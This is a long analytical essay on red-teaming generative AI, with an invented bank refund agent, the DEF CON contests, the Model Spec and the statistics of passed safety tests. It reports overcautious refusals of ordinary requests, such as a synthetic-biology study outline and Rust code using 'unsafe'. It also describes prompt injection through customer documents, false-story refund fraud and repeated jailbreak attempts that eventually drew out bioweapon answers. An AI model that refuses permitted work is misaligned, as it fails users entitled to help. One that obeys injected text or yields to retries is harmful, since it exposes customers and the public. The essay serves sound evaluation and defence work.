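Gillespie and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, ask who decides what counts as harm, a question that comes before the choice of actor. They compare AI red teaming with the early years of social media, when companies asked their own engineers and other employees to decide what to remove. Those employees often underestimated harm to women and minorities because few of them had experienced it. A red team drawn from a similar group could write a careful threat model that still leaves out the people most at risk. A report summarised in Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* goes further and argues that public involvement should be central to testing.

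Gillespie and colleagues accept that red teams probe for security weaknesses, and note that a tester may also play a harmless user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. They argue that such tests depend on judgements about values, and that technical skill does not qualify anyone to make those judgements alone.

Sinha and colleagues partly agree, and would bring in psychologists or sociologists when a test covers harm to mental health, and chemists or virologists when it covers weapons. This makes their proposal more sensible, but it stretches the idea of a security red team a long way. A sociologist who studies how a chatbot treats immigrants has no need to imitate an attacker, and may learn more from ordinary conversations than from hostile ones.

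### How teams work in practice

Both sides of this debate assume that an organisation will let its red team choose a sensible target and report what it finds. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to AI red teaming in China, including company testers, outside contractors, engineers and university researchers. More than half had done the work for less than a year.

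The testers' threat models often lacked detail. One tester at a social media company worked from a list of keywords that a chatbot must not use, and said his team's discussions did not go beyond it. An outside expert on a government project received four or five thousand banned terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. Such a list specifies forbidden outputs, but not who might want them or what damage they could do. When the researchers asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent.

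Eleven interviewees said testing came after the product was built, and four described tests just before release, when a serious finding could delay the launch. One said his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the team should "let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. Another team found it could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather system. Managers at first liked the fake disaster warnings the attacks produced and thought they might be useful for publicity, but later they angrily ordered the team to stop.

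Proper rules of engagement could have helped, because they would have set the scope and the grounds for stopping before anyone knew the results. But they would not have given the testers much power. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team had only four part-time interns.

Some people both attacked a system and recommended repairs, which blurred the line between red and blue teams. Combining the roles can speed up repairs, but one interviewee warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the faults those developers expect. Of the 15 red teamers the researchers asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on them. Interviewees called the tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

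Ren and colleagues recruited interviewees through professional networks and personal referrals. All of them worked in China, where government lists of forbidden terms shape some of the testing. The interviews therefore do not show how common these problems are at American or European developers, though launch deadlines and bosses who dislike bad news are not unique to China.

### A bank agent that can issue refunds

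Lindholt, the invented bank, now plans to give its customers an AI agent. The agent can read a customer's account, look at documents the customer sends, and refund fees or disputed card payments of up to €150 without asking a member of staff. An outside company supplies the model. Lindholt's main fears are losing money and exposing customers' data, and its red team works back from them to this threat model:

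| Attacker | Goal | Resources | Access at the start | Known methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Undeserved refunds | Spare evenings and tips from online forums | One account and the chat window | False stories, jailbreaks |
| Fraud gang | Undeserved refunds in bulk | Programmers and 500 accounts opened with false papers | Those accounts and the chat window | The same methods, automated |
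| Outsider | A customer's financial details | Some technical skill | Documents that the customer may pass to the agent | Prompt injection |
| Thief | The customer's money | A stolen password | The customer's account | Logging in and asking politely |
| Dishonest employee | Refunds for friends | Knowledge of the bank | The agent's settings | Raising the refund limit |

The bank and the testers then agree on the rules of engagement:

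- The testers attack the live agent through dummy accounts, and refunds go to an account that the bank controls.
- They may try each method up to 2,000 times but must stop once they have collected €10,000.
- If the agent reveals a real customer's data, they stop at once and tell the control team.
- The fraud department does not know about the test.
- The model's supplier gives written permission, because its usage policy might otherwise forbid the attacks.
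- The bank receives the report and tells the supplier about any weakness in the model itself.

The testers' best false story earns a €150 refund in 40 of 2,000 attempts, or 2 percent. The resulting losses depend on the attacker. If each of the gang's 500 accounts could make 100 attempts a day, the gang would collect about €150,000 daily. If Lindholt allowed each account only three refund requests a day, the gang would collect about €4,500 daily, and a dishonest customer with one account would average €9. The model would be as easy to fool as before, but an ordinary software limit would have cut the gang's expected takings by 97 percent. The bank could not have estimated these losses, or the effect of the limit, from the attack success rate alone.

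The rate also has to come from relevant attacks. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) give the example of a banking chatbot, where the rate can mislead if testers mostly ask about matters unrelated to banking. They also warn that a rate from one session may not recur in the next, which is one reason Lindholt allows so many attempts.

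Next, the testers look at the software and find that the €150 limit exists only in the agent's written instructions. The refund system pays whatever the agent orders, so a customer who fooled the agent could receive €50,000. A prompt tester might never have examined the refund system, and a traditional security tester might have assumed that the agent would obey its instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model that reads untrusted material may produce any output and reveal any private information it has received. Lindholt therefore moves the limit into the refund system and gives the agent access only to the account of the customer it is serving.

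So far, Sinha and colleagues' approach has worked well. Then an honest customer asks how long she has to dispute an €80 payment. The agent says 90 days, but the bank's limit is 30. She waits two months and loses her money. Nobody has attacked anything, no alarm has gone off, and the transcript looks like good service. If the agent handled 40,000 conversations a month and gave harmful advice in 0.5 percent of them, it would mislead 200 customers a month. The bank might have to pay for such mistakes, since a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a false claim by its customer-service chatbot.

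The threat model misses other harms too. The agent might believe fluent writers more readily than customers who write in a second language, even if each refusal looks reasonable on its own. It might also refund the wrong payment through its own error. CSET similarly notes that testing whether outsiders can trick an assistant into leaking data reveals little about whether the assistant might do damage by itself. A fix could also hurt honest customers. If Lindholt makes the agent more suspicious of sad stories, the attack success rate will fall, but the agent may also turn away a customer whose card really was stolen.

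Lindholt could add "honest customer" to its table, as Microsoft's threat model allows, but that row would need different tests, because the bank needs to know how often ordinary conversations go badly wrong and a red team looks for the rare one that does. The bank could check a random sample of the agent's answers about deadlines against the bank's rules, much as model validators compare predictions with outcomes. To look for bias, it could send the agent the same complaint several hundred times, in polished and in broken English, and compare the refunds.

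A customer who is frightened about debt is a harder problem, because no rulebook contains the right answer. Debt advisers could help, but they might not be enough. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on an AI therapy product for which psychologists had supplied standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them. Lindholt would have to ask people who have been in debt how the agent's answers come across.

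## What counts as a flaw in a generative model

Lindholt's refund agent told a customer that she had 90 days to dispute a payment. This was clearly a mistake, because the bank's written limit was 30 days. Other answers are harder to judge. If the agent had told her that another bank charged lower fees, her branch manager might have reported a fault, while she might have found the answer very useful. Nobody could say whether it was a flaw without knowing what the bank wanted the agent to do, which the bank may never have decided.

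### A finding needs a rule

Security testers seldom have this problem. If a tester at Lindholt opens a stranger's account and reads the balance, the bank already has a policy on who may read which accounts, and a screenshot proves the breach. A different policy could allow the same access. In Norway, for example, residents can look up their neighbours' taxable income, which would be a scandal in most countries.

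A security policy is part of a specification, which states what a system should and must not do. Most software has a fairly narrow specification, even if it isn't all written down, so a payroll program that prints a poem is clearly broken. Users may ask a general chatbot for a poem, a payroll calculation or advice on a divorce, and its developer cannot list the right answers in advance.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can show that a model has departed from its purpose unless the developer has stated that purpose. The paper mentions lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbots, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered. The invented cases might have been within the system's known error rate, or they might have been a sign of a deeper problem that the developer should have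 disclosed. Deciding which requires knowing what error rate the developer expected and whether it intended the chatbot for legal work.

### Four answers to judge

The security model fits well when a chatbot leaks a customer's data, but not when it gives a biased answer, explains something dangerous that is also in the public library, or refuses a harmless question.

If a customer asks about her mortgage and the chatbot gives her another customer's address, the answer breaks both the bank's policy and data protection law. One such answer is enough to count as a flaw, and the tester doesn't need to know why she asked. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the term "consentive" for risks like this, where people agree on the definition and the danger whatever the context. The paper puts material for phishing in the same category, which seems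 too simple. Lindholt's red team sent deceptive emails to the bank's staff as part of an approved test, and it would not have been a flaw for a chatbot to help write them.

Bias usually shows up only across many answers. Suppose testers send the refund agent the same complaint 300 times in polished English and 300 times in broken English, and it pays 150 of the polished complaints but only 120 of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 70 such tests, so the agent probably treats the two groups differently. With 30,000 complaints of each kind, a gap of one percentage point would be just as convincing, so the bank also has to decide how large a gap it will tolerate.

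Testers often check whether a model will give out dangerous information by asking it how to build a bomb, although Wikipedia and popular fiction contain related information. Feffer and colleagues explain that many developers have said their models should not answer, so an answer shows that the safeguards are brittle. Such an answer breaks the developer's rule but may not make anyone more dangerous. However, a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions and correct a beginner's mistakes, so it could add to the danger even when a book contains the same information.

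Refusals are easy to overlook because they look safe, and a test that counts only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused everything. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model with a filter for biological risks, refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology. Several larger models also refused to write ordinary code that used a feature named "unsafe" in the programming language Rust, while smaller ones treated the request as harmless.

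Researchers have mostly studied risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with disputed risks, 19 dealt only with risks on which people agree, 14 covered both, and 2 covered neither.

### Two contests at DEF CON

The hacker conference DEF CON tried two ways of deciding what counts as a flaw. In 2023, the organisers of its public AI contest set the tasks. In 2024, participants had to show that a model did not behave as its documentation described.

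| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Target | Eight language models | One model, OLMo, with its safety filter |
| Task | Draw bad output from a model on 21 topics | Show that the model departs from its documentation |
| Result | More than 17,000 conversations | 200 written reports |
| Rewards | Computer hardware for the winners | $7,400 in bounties, from a pool of $10,000 |

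Participants in the 2023 contest exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, include two of the tasks. One was to persuade a model playing a company's systems administrator to grant administrator rights. The other was to get the model to claim a qualification it did not have, such as a therapist's licence.

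These tasks gave participants definite goals but did not account for what each developer had promised. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection. A rude answer from a research model might not have broken any promise. ITPro Today observed that stories of chatbots going wrong often leave unclear whether the tool was working as intended.

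The organisers also found that the most successful methods were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People tell chatbots about their preferences and circumstances, and in doing so can steer a model towards a false answer without meaning to. A definition of a flaw that required an attacker would exclude those cases.

For the 2024 contest, the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, wrote a new model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The institute deliberately promised too much in the card, including support for all common uses of a language model. Over two days, a panel from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each report described an important problem, supported it with evidence, and contradicted the card. According to CSET (2024), participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically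 likely to produce bad output, because a model's answers vary at random.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they gave a single example of a known problem. McGregor and colleagues do not say how many it eventually accepted. One security engineer arrived with a series of jailbreaks that had each worked once, and was annoyed when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced $50 payments for interesting single examples and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for single examples by the end of the day. The engineer was annoyed again, but he learned to show that whole groups of inputs got past the filter, and eventually earned $2,350.

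Another participant, a policy researcher, read the card's broad promise as covering legal advice and showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with invented material. The panel accepted this as a flaw and changed the card to say that the model was not for legal advice, which warned responsible users but did not change OLMo itself.

The organisers drew several practical lessons:

- Developers should state what the system is for, because test scores alone do not tell anyone what to expect of it.
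- The documentation should cover the whole system. The organisers discovered during the contest that they had connected the filter in a more permissive way than they intended, which made jailbreaks easier.
- Small payments keep newcomers interested, but they need limits.
- Participants need examples of good reports and a way to label the model's answers by hand. Automatic scores caused more confusion than they were worth.
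- Judges need expertise in the subject of each report. A developer that cannot judge reports about medical advice, say, should consider prohibiting that use.

The 2024 design is better at finding flaws a developer can act on because it distinguishes recurring failures from one-off bad answers. But it works only if the developer has promised something about the model. OLMo's card was easy to challenge because it contained deliberate exaggerations. Under the same rules, a model would have hardly any flaws if its developer promised almost nothing.

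### Why severity scores fit poorly

Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, so that they know which to fix first. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attacker could reach the system, whether the attacker needs an account or an unwitting user's help, and how badly the attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data.

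A hole that lets anyone on the internet read all the data on a server but not change it scores 7.5 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, with 3.6 points for the damage and 3.9 for the ease of attack. If the attacker first has to log in as an ordinary user, the score falls to 6.5. If the attacker instead has to be physically at the machine, it falls to 4.6. Scorers may still disagree, but they can check most of their answers against the server.

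Suppose a chatbot gives someone with an eating disorder advice on eating less. Nobody has stolen or altered any data, and the service is still running. There is no damage in any of the three categories, so the formula gives a score of 0.

Adding a category for harm to people would help only a little, because the scorer would also have to know who was asking. McGregor and colleagues found that whether an output was harmful sometimes depended on the user's state of mind, and that refusing could be wrong if the user had a good reason to ask. Some material, such as certain pictures of religious figures, is illegal or taboo in one culture and welcome in another.

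The harm also depends on what else is available, so identical transcripts can lead to different amounts of harm. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a dangerous procedure and ten of them intend to hurt someone. If nine of the ten could have followed a library book just as well, the chatbot has made a difference to one. If the book is useless to anyone without training and the chatbot supplies the missing explanations, it has made a difference to all ten.

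A single score would hide these differences. It would be more useful to report separately how often the behaviour occurs, who is likely to encounter it, what it could lead to, and what the same person could easily find elsewhere. Some of those entries would be guesses, but readers could see which ones.

### Judges who disagree

Even with a definition, someone has to decide whether each answer meets it. People can agree quite well when the question is narrow. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts who labelled possible jailbreaks reached 95 percent agreement, while the best automated judge, an early version of GPT-4, reached 88 percent. Agreement was much lower when Anthropic's reviewers rated attacks in 2022 without a definition of "harmful".

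Testers with thousands of answers to check usually use software to judge them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 answers. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and three were general chat models prompted to grade the answers. The classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful answers, while the chat models caught between 6 and 65 percent. About one in six of the answers the classifier flagged was harmless.

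For every 100 answers that people considered harmful, the classifier would therefore report about 117, while the chat models would report from six or seven to about 80. A developer could cut its reported attack success rate by more than 90% by changing only the judge. Gao recommends that researchers check their judge against human labels, publish the results and correct the success rate for false alarms. If the judge misses most harmful answers, that correction would lower the success rate further and make the tested model look even safer, so readers also need to know how many harmful answers the judge misses.

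Judges can do even worse when the model being tested is under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many judges performed close to random guessing on some models. Attacks can distort a model's writing until it no longer resembles the harmful text the judges learned from. Averaged scores from several judges did not clearly match human ratings, presumably because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

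### The charge of "security theater"

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming comes close to this when companies and officials present it as an answer to every risk from generative AI.

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, including the 2023 DEF CON contest. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold a model. Examples of that behaviour were published for only three of the exercises, and a full account of what the exercise cost for none. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether they had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues fear that red teaming could become a stamp of approval, where a company announces that it tested its model but leaves out what it found.

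The missing information about repairs counts against the AI developers more than the fact that none of them withheld a model. Lindholt kept handling payments after its red team changed a dummy order, and nobody would have expected it to stop, but the bank had to give the authority a repair plan with a cause and a date for each finding. The lack of a definition of failure is also more damaging than the decision not to withhold a model, because a company that has never said what would count as a bad result can describe any result as a success.

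Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do effective work in private, and that all six exercises revealed behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They mainly criticise what people publicly claim for red teaming, and that criticism is convincing.

### Published rules as a specification

Some AI developers now publish rules for how their models should behave, which partly settles what counts as a flaw. The best known are in OpenAI's Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". The Spec has a few hard rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override and many defaults that users and developers can change. For instance, a rude answer is not a flaw if the user asked the model to make fun of him.

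Rules like these can also make an unnecessary refusal a flaw. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it insists on an ethical justification first. A tester could report that breach without proving that it hurt anyone.

OpenAI also measures how well its models comply with the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Spec. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87 percent. This partly answers Feffer and colleagues, because OpenAI has published a standard and evidence that its models fall short of it. But the prompts are simple and everyday rather than adversarial, and a breach of a safety rule counts for no more in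 the score than a lapse in tone. One of OpenAI's own models does the grading, using the Spec and a short note on what compliance means for each prompt, because the researchers found that the notes made the grading more accurate than the Spec alone.

The rules sometimes conflict, too. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and studied how models from four companies responded. Five OpenAI models all broke the 2025 version of the Spec on 9.7 percent of the requests where they differed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they differed least. In some cases, answering would have broken a safety rule, while refusing would have broken the rule to assume that users mean well. Questions about dangerous information that is also in a library can easily create this conflict. The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflicts, so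 conflicts are probably much rarer in ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues also gave three AI judges the full Spec and 5,000 answers. One judge found a problem in 48 percent of the answers and the other two in about 36 percent. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A bank's compliance department would recognize one of the disputes, which was over a model's explanation of a simplified formula for assessing loans. One judge accepted the explanation as education, while another considered it financial advice without the necessary disclaimer.

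In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of its style rules and admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

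The change may well produce better behaviour, since no list of rules can cover every conversation, but it does not make a tester's job easier. It is simpler to prove that a model gave three poems when the developer asked for one than that it showed too little care. Examples could make a lack of care easier to prove, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new ones have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. He also notes that the five values often conflict.

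Another weakness is that the company being tested writes the rules. OpenAI treats a mismatch between the model and the Spec that arises in training as a serious bug, but it may resolve the mismatch by changing either one. Sometimes the Spec is wrong and should be changed, but changing it could also turn an embarrassing flaw into behaviour that breaks no rule. Once OLMo's card disclaimed legal advice, for example, the model's faulty legal advice no longer contradicted the card. Banks also write many of their own security policies, but they cannot rewrite data protection law after a leak. The Spec also covers only the model, while customers use a product that adds filters, memory and monitoring.

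Lindholt could write something much narrower for its refund agent, listing the tasks the agent may perform, attaching the bank's deadlines and refund rules, and setting a limit of, say, one wrong deadline in 1,000 answers. McGregor and colleagues call this approach "allowlisting", because the developer names the permitted uses and treats everything else as forbidden. The 90-day answer would then be a provable flaw. But the agent might refuse to help a customer who asked how to protect her savings from a violent husband, and the tester would have to record that it had followed its rules.

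## What a passed test proves

Attacks can reveal holes in a system but cannot show that it has none. Computer security specialists learned this in the early 1970s, and some concluded that a record of failed attacks was no reason to trust a computer. Nobody knows how to apply the alternative they proposed to a whole language model, so AI developers have to work out how much confidence a passed test justifies. They can calculate this fairly well for ordinary use, but the mathematics is much less helpful when someone is attacking the model.

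### The lesson from Multics

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but tiger teams kept breaking into the machines available. One response was to repair each hole and send the team back in, a routine that specialists came to call "penetrate and patch". *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the Air Force to build its systems differently instead. A team's failure to get in doesn't prove that the holes are gone, because the team may have run out of ideas, and an attacker needs only one hole that the defenders haven't closed.

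Anderson's alternative was a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks programs' attempts to reach data. It must be tamper-proof, check every attempt, and be small enough for people to examine completely. Trust in the system would then rest on an argument about its design.

Two years later, Paul Karger and Roger Schell reported on their attacks on Multics for the Air Force. They thought it more secure than other systems of its day, but they still found significant vulnerabilities. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered those flaws much less important than their demonstration that malicious software could subvert the system's protection. One such method is a trap door, a hidden way in that opens only for someone who knows the secret. Testers could attack a system for years without triggering one. According to Multicians, a website about Multics, nobody ever discovered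 a trap door in the later 6180 version, but that doesn't show there was none, because a well-hidden one could have gone unnoticed.

The attacks did lead to improvements. The 6180's designers moved crucial checks from software into hardware, and developers tracked down many bugs. Van Vleck, in *B2 Security Evaluation*, credits research led by Schell with producing explicit models of the rules for secret government documents. Verification depends on such models for the same reason testers need a specification. Lippard, who fixed some of the bugs, writes in *Lessons for information security from Multics* (2007) that Multics became the first commercial operating system to earn a B2 security rating from the US government. The highest grade, A1, required a formally verified design.

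Karger and Schell thought that even with these improvements, Multics was suitable only for a fairly benign environment. To withstand professional attackers, they considered it essential to rebuild the system around a "security kernel", a small core whose correctness people could verify. Thirty years later, they saw few, if any, fundamentally new vulnerabilities, but most products had no security kernel and lacked many of Multics's other protections.

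*A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, defended penetration testing as a cost-effective tool to use until designs like the security kernel arrived. Most organisations never got those designs, so this modest case for testing still holds.

A language model is a poor candidate for a security kernel because it contains billions of numbers, and nobody can predict what it will do by reading them. But developers can put small, checkable controls around it. When the invented bank Lindholt moved its €150 refund limit out of the agent's instructions and into the refund system, it built something close to Anderson's reference monitor. The agent cannot change the limit, the system checks every refund against it, and a programmer can read the relevant code in an afternoon. If the code is right, no single refund will exceed €150, however badly the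 agent behaves. The bank has only test results as evidence that the agent's advice about deadlines is correct.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose Lindholt's testers check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no bad advice. If the agent fails in a share p of all conversations, the chance that n independent ones all go well is (1 − p)^n. The testers want the failure rate at which a clean result would have been quite unlikely, say 5 percent:

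(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the testers would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three and say the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for one bank, but a chatbot with the same result and a million uses a day could still fail almost 1,000 times daily. The developer would need three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

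The true failure rate could be far lower, but even a chatbot that failed once in 10,000 uses would pass a 3,000-trial test about 74 percent of the time. At a million uses a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

The bound also holds only if the testers notice every failure. If a judge catches only a share c of them, the bound rises to 3/(cn). The weakest automated judge in the earlier comparison caught 6 percent of harmful answers. If that judge flagged no failures in 3,000 trials, the result would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 60, or about 16,700 failures in a million uses.

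Developers can also invalidate the calculation by testing until they pass. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5 percent chance of passing the test. If the developer separately tests 20 trivially different versions, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. A reader who sees only the successful test would not know about the others.

### Estimating what the testers have not seen

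The rule of three applies when testers have found no failures. If they have found some, they can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely they are to find a new kind. The only count of failures it requires is the number of kinds they have seen exactly once.

Suppose the testers sort 3,000 conversations by what happened in them. Most went well, and these count as one kind. Several kinds of mistake appeared repeatedly, and six other kinds appeared once each. The estimated chance that the next conversation will be of a new kind is 6/3,000, or 0.2 percent.

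We can see why by picking one of the 3,000 conversations at random and treating it as the last. It would have been new only if no other conversation was of the same kind, which is true of exactly six. More generally, if kind i turns up with probability p_i, the expected number of kinds seen once in n trials is the sum over all kinds of n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the chance that the last trial shows a kind absent from the n − 1 before it. When n is large, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is almost the same.

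Alan Turing developed the method with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought their statistics into software testing, mainly for fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs. A "species" might be a route that an input takes through the code.

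*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the estimate to a campaign that has found no errors. The first error would be something new, so the chance that the next input produces an error is no greater than the chance that it produces anything new. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and 50 routes have appeared exactly once, the estimated upper limit on the chance of an error is 50 in a million.

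In this example the rule of three gives a tighter limit, 3 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is useful because it shows whether testing is still turning up new behaviour. If the estimate has hardly fallen in the past week, it would be too early to stop testing, even if every result so far is harmless.

The estimate is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a program's code, because routes through code are fairly objective, while someone has to decide when two answers are of the same kind. If Lindholt's testers sorted conversations only into good and bad, they would soon have seen both kinds more than once, and the estimate would be zero. If they treated every different wording as a new kind, nearly every conversation would be unique and the estimate would approach 100 percent. They should therefore fix their categories before they see the answers.

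### When an attacker chooses the input

Both calculations treat the next input as a random draw from the same source as the tests. This can be nearly true of an honest customer's question, but not of an attacker's message.

The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for all possible inputs, weighted by how often people send each one. Testing puts an upper limit on that average. Suppose one strange message always makes Lindholt's agent pay a refund, and an honest customer would send it once in a billion conversations. The message adds one billionth to the failure rate, so even three million random trials would almost certainly miss it. But a fraudster who discovers the message can send it every time, so the failure rate in his conversations is 100 percent.

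Even without an adversary, conditions left out of a test can cause a failure, as they did at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

A system that passes a random test made up entirely of hostile messages may still fail against a real attacker. If 3,000 jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1%, at 95% confidence, on the success rate of an attacker who draws from the same collection. That bound does not apply to a real attacker, who would notice the refusals and try something else.

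### The hundredth try

Generative models add another difficulty. Because their answers vary, one refusal shows only that an attack doesn't always work.

If a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
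| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Attackers benefit from repetition in practice too. In 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tried basic jailbreaks on four language models. When it repeated each attack five times, it got harmful responses in 90 to 100 percent of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts about a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first but eventually answered.

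The formula works for one prompt with a known p, but it can be very inaccurate when p is an average over many prompts. The GPT-5.5 system card, which describes OpenAI's tests, reports that the model solved 66.7 percent of AISI's hardest short hacking tasks on a single try and 90.5 percent when it had five. If every task had been equally hard, five tries should have raised the figure to 99.6 percent. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed in difficulty, and that the model had almost no chance on some of them however often it tried. Jailbreaks presumably differ too, so testers should report how success rates vary across prompts as well as the average.

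Repetition helps the defender when an attacker needs many successes in a row. OpenAI argues in its system card for GPT-5.6 that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, an attacker would complete 100 steps without a failure about once in 38,000 attempts. But this holds only if one failure ends the attempt, for example because the company closes the account. If the attacker can retry the failed step, 100 steps take about 111 tries on average. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on how well the company detects and bans attackers. It also doesn't apply to universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without a redesign. Testers treat these as the most serious kind for that reason.

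### Forecasting rare failures

A failed attack contains more information than the rule of three uses. Suppose two models each refuse 1,000 harmful prompts. The first had at most a one in a trillion chance of complying with any of them, while the second had a one in 50 chance of complying with its worst prompt. The rule gives both the same bound, although the second is closer to failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict how a model will behave when many more people use it. For each test prompt they measure the "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many answers. With less computation, they can instead choose a harmful sentence in advance and calculate its probability from those the model assigns to each successive fragment of text,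 without generating any answers.

They then look at the worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that the far end of such a distribution often has a simple shape. Here it implies that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities on a suitable scale and extend it.

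In this invented example, the testers measure the first two rows and forecast the rest:

| Prompts | Elicitation probability that one prompt exceeds | −ln Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 2.7 |

Each number in the last column is two thirds of the one above it. All 1,000 test prompts would probably have failed, but the forecast is that a million prompts would include a prompt that works about once in 15 tries.

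To check the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made each forecast from a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared it with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when the team used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

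The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), which is larger than those percentages suggest, so some forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin. Many of the probabilities were so small that even such an error would hardly matter. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telltale word. The average error there was a factor of about 1.5, and in three quarters of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

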